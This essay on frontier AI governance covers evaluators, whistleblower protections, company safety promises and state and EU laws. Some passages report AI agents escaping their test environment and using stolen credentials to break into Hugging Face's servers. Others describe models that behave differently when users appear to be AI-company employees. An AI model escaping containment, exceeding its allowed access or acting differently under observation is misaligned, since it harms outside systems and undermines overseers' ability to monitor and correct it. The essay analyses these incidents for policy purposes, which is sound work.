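Models that recognise their testers add to the difficulty. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but with employees of AI companies the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer. Embedded evaluators who work on a developer's own systems may look like employees to the model. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer models no longer reveal this. Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by studying records of ordinary use, though Steinhardt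 cautions that random samples of those records won't help anyone anticipate new problems.

Embedding evaluators in the company helps most with the objection that reviews are too slow. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models came out on 5 November, about sixteen weeks later, and a developer can release another model in that time. An evaluator who stays inside the company can start on the next model while it is still training. Company procedures also change more slowly than models, so a finding about them, such as that nobody reads the monitoring alerts, may stay useful for a year. But even six people with full access can't watch every training run, and they will often depend on an employee to tell them which one has gone wrong.

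## Channels for staff who raise safety concerns

Executives, directors and internal auditors all rely on employees for information about safety problems. An executive can stop an unmonitored training run only after learning about it, and a board committee learns that a model escaped its test environment only if someone who read the logs reports it. Auditors can search the records themselves, but an engineer who knows which record matters can save them weeks. That engineer takes a personal risk by speaking up, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

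Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees who raise concerns matter a great deal. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the frauds that someone other than management exposed, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

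Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can often collect a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Nobody has a comparable count for AI safety, where employees usually can't expect a reward and the problem they see may not be illegal.

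### The route of a concern

An engineer who notices that nobody is reading the alerts from a training run would normally tell a manager, then the safety team, then an executive, and go to the board or an auditor if that failed. The regulator and the public usually come last. The table shows what California's SB 53 protects at each step for an employee whose job includes managing the most serious risks.

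| Who hears it | Protection under SB 53 | How the concern gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes, for a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act | The manager files it as a bug to fix after launch |
| Safety team | Yes, if the colleague also manages these risks and can investigate or correct the problem | The team agrees but doesn't control the schedule |
| Executive | Yes, if the executive has authority over the employee | The deadline wins and nobody records the refusal |
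| Board | Yes, through an anonymous channel at large developers | Directors get a vague summary months later |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | None | The employee doesn't know what the company allows them to share |
| Regulator | Yes, for the state attorney general or a federal authority | Officials lack the expertise or power to act |
| Public | None | The employee can't prove the claim without revealing secrets |

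Each extra person who has to relay a safety concern makes it less likely to get through. If four people each pass on 80% of the concerns they receive, only about 41% get through all four. Those that do have often been toned down along the way, because people don't want to alarm their boss over something that may turn out to be nothing.

Many concerns never reach a reporting channel. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of getting a bad reputation.

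Safety teams can also lose influence gradually. In 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern at technology companies in which executives back a safety team for a while, then lose interest as commercial pressure grows. Some of the team's members eventually go public, and the company breaks up the team and announces that safety is now everyone's job. This is another example of the problem of many hands, and it leaves engineers with no obvious person to tell about their concerns.

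### The warnings at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees bypassed most of the reporting route by writing directly to top executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which the two worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They sent the emails months before OpenAI's models broke into outside systems. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to be released on time. The workers said OpenAI added no security protocols, according to the story's opening, which Marcus (2026) quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

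OpenAI then missed more warnings, this time from its own systems. In late May, it saw models leaving their test environment but let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The agents later used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. In an August technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed several signals (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

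OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for such reports and needs to improve faster, according to a Chinese summary of the Times story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). The summary also cites employees as saying that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most of the everyday security decisions, with Sam Altman less involved. Their account gives more detail than OpenAI's published framework about who would have had to act on the emails.

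Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, took up the warnings in a letter to Altman on 29 October. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the emails when it answered Casar's earlier questions on 31 August. The same day, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. A replay is easier than a live incident because the engineers knew what had happened, but the result is decent evidence that the employees had identified a gap worth closing.

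The executives deserve some leniency because we are judging them in hindsight. They presumably receive many warnings, and most launches they might delay would have gone fine. The two employees objected to the monitoring, but the published accounts don't suggest that they predicted a break-in. Still, the executives could have asked what better monitoring would require, written down why they refused it, and sent both the warning and the refusal to the Safety and Security Committee. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the directors saw the emails.

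The published accounts don't suggest that OpenAI punished either employee, so a law against retaliation would have done little for them. They needed someone who had to give them a proper answer.

### Three dismissals in October

The second case is about retaliation, or at least the fear of it. News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases.

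OpenAI first said that the three fired researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

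OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and learned that they had used Signal, with messages set to disappear, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research at the time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

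Each of the three gave a separate account:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He was working on an agreement between companies to keep models possible to monitor, and said that he had coordinated with directors and executives and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
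- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's model designs to The Information, and pointed out that the story had damaged their own work. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

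OpenAI replied that the violations went beyond contact with an outside evaluator and that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. It also gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo also expressed strong agreement with the researchers' recommendations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

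The public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI retaliated. Disappearing messages hinder an investigation because the company can no longer check what its staff shared, but they are also an ordinary privacy setting. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the rule, the alleged breach, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same.

OpenAI handled the dismissals badly even if it was right about the breaches. An employer may have good legal reasons not to discuss a former employee in public, but it can still tell the employee in writing which rule they broke. If the three are correct that they got no such explanation, their colleagues can't tell which conversations with METR are safe and will probably have fewer of them, whatever OpenAI intended. The letter therefore asked the company to specify how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

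Other cases at OpenAI are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said a major reason was a memo about weak security that he had shared with directors, while OpenAI accused him of leaking. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary from that year, cautions that his account is only one side of the story. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) observes that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

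### What changed after 2024

In 2024, OpenAI's departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take the shares and released most former staff from the promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, to create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the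 risks the employees feared came from legal conduct.

OpenAI has since published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic promised in its 2024 safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. California and EU law now provide some of the protections requested in the letter, but neither provides all of them.

### What the laws protect

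California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors or most other staff, so a product engineer who discovered a group of escaped AI agents might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53, for instance by ignoring its own published safety framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this high threshold, but an employee who can point to a broken promise in the framework doesn't have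 to meet it.

Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee a monthly update on the investigation and on any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. An email to an executive doesn't trigger either duty, but if the two OpenAI employees had used a channel like this, the executives would have had to update them every month, and the directors might have read the warning before July.

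If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This makes retaliation easier to prove. But a conversation with METR or Redwood Research isn't a protected report, so Korbak and Balesni would probably have to show that OpenAI dismissed them for something they had raised internally or with the authorities.

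The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, covering employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Each country decides whether companies have to accept anonymous reports. People can also go straight to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has run an encrypted, anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The Directive also protects some public disclosures, such as those made when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

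A European whistleblower still needs a suspected breach to report. Constantin noted that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face incident, in which case an employee who warned about it might have had no breach to report. The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap by listing non-retaliation against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy risk culture. A researcher employed in San Francisco may also struggle to use the protections in European countries' employment laws.

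The US has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals in August.

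Grassley's standard suits frontier AI better than California's because an engineer who sees a missing safeguard can rarely estimate how many people might die as a result. Its wording comes from the law protecting federal employees, so courts and agencies already have decades of experience with it.

### Secrets and disclosure

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Competitors could copy a more efficient training method, and attackers could exploit an unrepaired security flaw. OpenAI also has reason to worry about spying, since police arrested one of its engineers in 2026 for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company can't let every employee decide alone which secrets to disclose.

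But staff can raise many safety concerns without revealing company secrets. A competitor would learn very little from a report that nobody is monitoring the newest models during tests, and a regulator could act on it. Confidentiality and reporting conflict more when a model's design is itself dangerous, for instance because it makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The person who hears that concern has to understand the design and keep it confidential.

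The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive similarly treats a necessary disclosure of trade secrets as lawful if the whistleblower meets its conditions. Neither rule helps much when the dangerous conduct is legal. To protect American employees in that situation, Congress would need to extend the protection to reports of serious risk.

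The public learned of the two ignored warnings from employees who were not authorised to talk to the press. Nolan (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* by arguing that AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. According to sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. Companies that want fewer leaks and public resignations should make sure their private channels for raising concerns work.

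Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't punish anyone. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. AI engineers could report a disabled monitor to a similar body, but their anonymity would be harder to protect because so few companies develop frontier models that a single technical detail could identify the team.

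A company could give each concern raised internally a number, a deadline and a named person who has to answer it. The concern would go to the board committee automatically if the person who raised it rejects the answer or gets none within two weeks. Some escalations would be trivial, and the committee's staff could sort through them. The company could also list what employees may share with outside evaluators without permission, and provide a channel for this that keeps a record. OpenAI could then discipline an employee for moving a sensitive conversation to disappearing messages, and the employee would have known the rule beforehand.

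The committee could also review any decision to dismiss someone who had raised a safety concern in the previous year, before the dismissal took effect. An employee expecting to lose their job might file a concern to delay it. To limit this, the committee could complete its review in a week and check only whether the company had evidence of a breach and had treated similar breaches the same way. The company could suspend the employee's access to its systems during the review.

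## What binds a company to its safety promises

A developer could adopt all of these rules for handling staff concerns, then drop them when an employee first raises an awkward one. Most safety promises in the industry have this weakness, because the company that made them can also withdraw them. How firmly a promise binds depends on who can enforce it and who must agree to any change.

### Who can enforce a promise, and who can undo it

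The table ranks eight sources of binding force, starting with the weakest.

| Source | AI example | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The White House accord | Nobody | The company |
| Self-written framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's own board | The same board |
| Contract | OpenAI's agreement with Transluce | The other party | Both parties together, or either one by not renewing |
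| Corporate charter | The Anthropic trust's right to appoint four directors | The trust, in court | The directors and several groups of stockholders |
| Statement to investors | Anthropic's share prospectus | Shareholders and the securities regulator | Nobody, once investors have bought |
| Settlement with a state | OpenAI's memorandum with California | The attorney general | The company and the state together |
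| Statute | California's SB 53 | The attorney general | The legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| Licence | Cruise's permits for driverless cars | The regulator, without suing first | The legislature |

The White House announced no way to enforce its accord with major AI developers (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). A company's safety framework is a little stronger than a pledge because staff plan their work around it and directors usually have to approve changes, though they can do so whenever they like.

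A contract lets an outsider sue, but usually only over its own interests. Transluce could complain if OpenAI withheld promised records, but not if OpenAI launched a reckless model. A charter is harder to change, since an amendment can require votes from groups with different interests. A company has to persuade public officials or legislators to release it from a settlement or a statute.

The ranking measures how hard a rule is to escape, not how much it demands. For example, a contract that required outside tests before every launch would do more for safety than a statute that only required the company to publish a web page.

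Frontier developers don't need a licence in the United States to release a language model, but companies that run driverless cars in California need permits. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying, among other reasons, that the company had misrepresented safety information. Another state agency fined Cruise $112,500 for misleading it about the crash, a very small sum for General Motors. The suspension immediately took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

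### What investors can sue over

Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026, the largest ever, raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the buyers, unlike the rest of the public, can sue over a false statement in the offering documents if it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, though directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated the claims properly.

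The Securities and Exchange Commission can also act against companies over what they tell investors about safety. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle charges that they misled investors about the 737 MAX after the crashes. Neither admitted the charges.

These laws require a company to be honest about its safety, which is a weaker duty than being safe. A developer takes a legal risk if it tells investors it will never release a dangerous model, but much less of one if it warns that it might. According to a Reuters report relayed by Duball, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus to expect "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and describes how autonomous models could cause more harm.

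Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements such as "safety is our priority". Investors can recover only their own losses, so harm to other people counts only if it lowers the share price.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, implied that the company would stop developing a model if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic hoped this would push its staff to build safeguards on time and encourage other developers to copy the policy. Both happened to some extent. The company built filters against biological and chemical weapons to meet its standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

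On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards. It had earlier planned to require itself to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers, but the new version makes this a recommendation for the whole industry instead.

Besides the problem of competitors who press on, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, tests were too ambiguous to show when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that better models arrive before the results. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company hoped. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards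 alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called its own top security level "currently not possible".

GovAI also reports an argument that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't.

The timing of the rewrite shows that a company can remove a promise it wrote itself when that promise might soon apply. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed both the threshold and the requirement.

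Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new Risk Reports cover some of the same ground. The company may also have been right that the old threshold was badly designed, but it was judging the rule just as the rule was about to become burdensome.

Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic first activated its stricter security standard and also narrowed it, so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could manage such a theft, and that the dangers it was guarding against mostly didn't depend on insider theft. The argument is reasonable, but again nobody outside the company had to accept it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

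Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. Because the policy is easy to revise, Anthropic can also make it stricter. In April, for example, it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer.

### The reaction, and the November statement

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

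GovAI's researchers also disliked the change at first, but later decided that an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. But they criticised Anthropic for letting people believe that the commitment was firm, and worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted nine developers out of twelve that had set conditions for halting a launch and eight that had set conditions for halting development; Anthropic was in both groups.

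The criticism returned in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the dangers of AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it faster, both signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, though they write for the center.

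*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' three charges against Anthropic. They say that it warns about self-improving AI but presents this ability to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is accurate, but the statement also accuses Anthropic of weakening its pledges "quietly", which is unfair to the February rewrite. Anthropic announced that change, explained it at length and kept the old versions online. "Quietly" better describes the original escape clause, which was in a footnote that few admirers of the promise seem to have noticed. The signatories ask readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but they don't propose a rule that would bind the company. They disagree about almost everything else in AI policy and would have struggled to agree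 on one.

### Clauses that depend on a rival

The escape clause began as a narrow exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

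Under the 2026 policy, by contrast, Anthropic starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them if its competitors are careful. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with highly capable models can make a good case for their safety, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay its own models until it does. One careless competitor would therefore release it from this promise. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that costs about the same, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

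OpenAI's clause is stricter, mainly because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival. In 2025, Google DeepMind wrote more loosely that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Meta's 2025 framework has a similar effect without an explicit escape clause. Its thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a competitor's model offers the same dangerous help, Meta's model is no longer unique in offering it, so Meta could treat the risk as lower without announcing an exception.

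Under all of these clauses, the company itself decides whether a rival has been careless enough to justify relaxing its own safeguards. It has to guess, because competitors keep many of their safeguards secret, and it benefits from guessing that those safeguards are weak. Two companies could then each cite the other's latest concession as a reason to relax their own safeguards further. OpenAI's condition prevents this if everyone adopts it, since two companies can't each be stricter than the other. It would also help if the company had to show an outside evaluator its evidence about the rival before relaxing any safeguards.

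### Does restraint hand the lead to others?

According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A serious argument for this view is that the public faces the combined risk from every developer, and one company's pause does not make the others careful. If the most careful company falls behind, it loses revenue, researchers and influence over governments, and it can no longer study the most capable models. A less careful company then makes the most important decisions.

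Some invented numbers show when the argument works. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful model. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if the careful company is first and 6% if the careless one is, so the overall chance is 4%. A long pause cuts the careful company's figure to 1%, but also cuts its chance of being first to 20%. The pause therefore raises the overall chance of a catastrophe to 5%.

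But a pause by a leading developer would also be alarming news. If it led governments to force better safeguards on the careless company, and that company's figure fell from 6% to 4%, the overall chance would be 3.4% and the pause would have been worthwhile. GovAI similarly says that a pause would be a credible signal of serious risk, whereas a report in which a company admits to a high risk and justifies the launch anyway would not get the same reaction.

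The argument therefore depends on how competitors and governments would respond, which nobody knows. It is strongest against a long pause by one company with several close rivals, and much weaker against a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in 2026 and is still one of the leading developers.

The case for dropping the pause rests on the absence of common rules, so anyone who accepts it should want a law that binds all the competitors. GovAI thought Anthropic had done less to get such a law than its own reasoning called for. Anthropic has also been accused of lobbying to weaken safety bills. If that is true, it is more damaging than the change to its policy, because the company would have worked against the kind of rules whose absence is the reason for dropping the pause.

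### What the laws require

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that apply to frontier developers. Illinois has added an audit requirement that starts in 2028.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
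| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The two American laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and impose their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain in it how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect their models from theft and manage the risks of using them internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the required strength of the safeguards.

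A developer must also publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the role any outside evaluators played in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use of its models.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will receive the reports and can write further rules. The office could matter more than the current differences between the two laws, because it can add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California instead relies on recommendations to its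 legislature to update the law's definitions.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow because the law defines a critical safety incident mostly by actual harm (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A model that escapes its developer's control counts as an incident if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. Without such harm, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that lawmakers narrowed some of these categories as the bill progressed. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on whether its agents' behaviour met the test for deception.

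In both California and New York, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. For other incidents, California gives the developer 15 days from when it discovers the incident. New York gives 72 hours, which can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company in New York couldn't delay the deadline by calling an escape a "configuration error" while its own logs showed otherwise.

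The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. They have to test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

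The code of practice for the EU AI Act is voluntary, so the Commission can't fine a company merely for departing from it. But signing it gives a developer an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission takes the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A developer that doesn't sign, like Meta, must show compliance by other means. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

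The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. It can also require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, which is a stronger power than the fine. This resembles the power to suspend a licence, although developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch.

### How a company's own words become enforceable

Without a law, a developer that breaks its framework faces criticism and perhaps difficult questions from its board. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The attorney general can also seek a penalty if the company makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable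 at the time are exempt.

Lena Ortiz, the internal auditor at the invented company, found four failures in 23 releases, but the company had publicly claimed to have kept its testing promise all year. Under SB 53, the missing tests could breach the framework and the public claim could be a false statement. The company could defend the claim as an honest mistake if nobody had known about the failures. Once the directors had read Ortiz's report, they could no longer repeat the claim in good faith.

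The law still lets a company choose what it promises. A company can replace a precise promise with a vague one, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change, so the public might not hear about the change for a month. A company that wanted to launch an untested model could lawfully change its testing rule first, although it would have to publicly justify the change.

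A company can also put its legal duties and its ambitions in separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework to address the laws and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The attorney general might therefore be unable to penalise a breach of the voluntary policy alone. Making a false statement about that policy would be riskier, because the ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

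In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own framework. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The dispute was partly about unclear wording, which the group argued OpenAI should have clarified before the launch. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

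The Hugging Face break-in drew a much stronger response. California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in mid-November. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

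Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a suit that accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety statements and of public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against conduct that harms the community. States could bring claims like these long before SB 53. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the hack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards. The court has not yet decided whether he is right, and California doesn't appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53.

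SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalties, and the RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI that relies instead on California's computer-hacking law, in which the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. If that argument succeeds, people could seek compensation when a model breaks into their systems, without waiting for an official to act.

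### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would give the federal government more power over frontier developers, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals would not override stronger state laws.

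The FRONTIER Act, led by Representative Lori Trahan, would require developers to let outside evaluators work within their development process. OpenAI can now let such an arrangement expire, but the Act would make it a legal duty. In September, Rubio-Licht relayed a report that OpenAI supported the Act. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, however, so the evaluators might have little to measure the company against.

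Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring a licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would involve the government most directly in a company's work. It would place government evaluators inside developers, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current pace several generations of models could come out before then.

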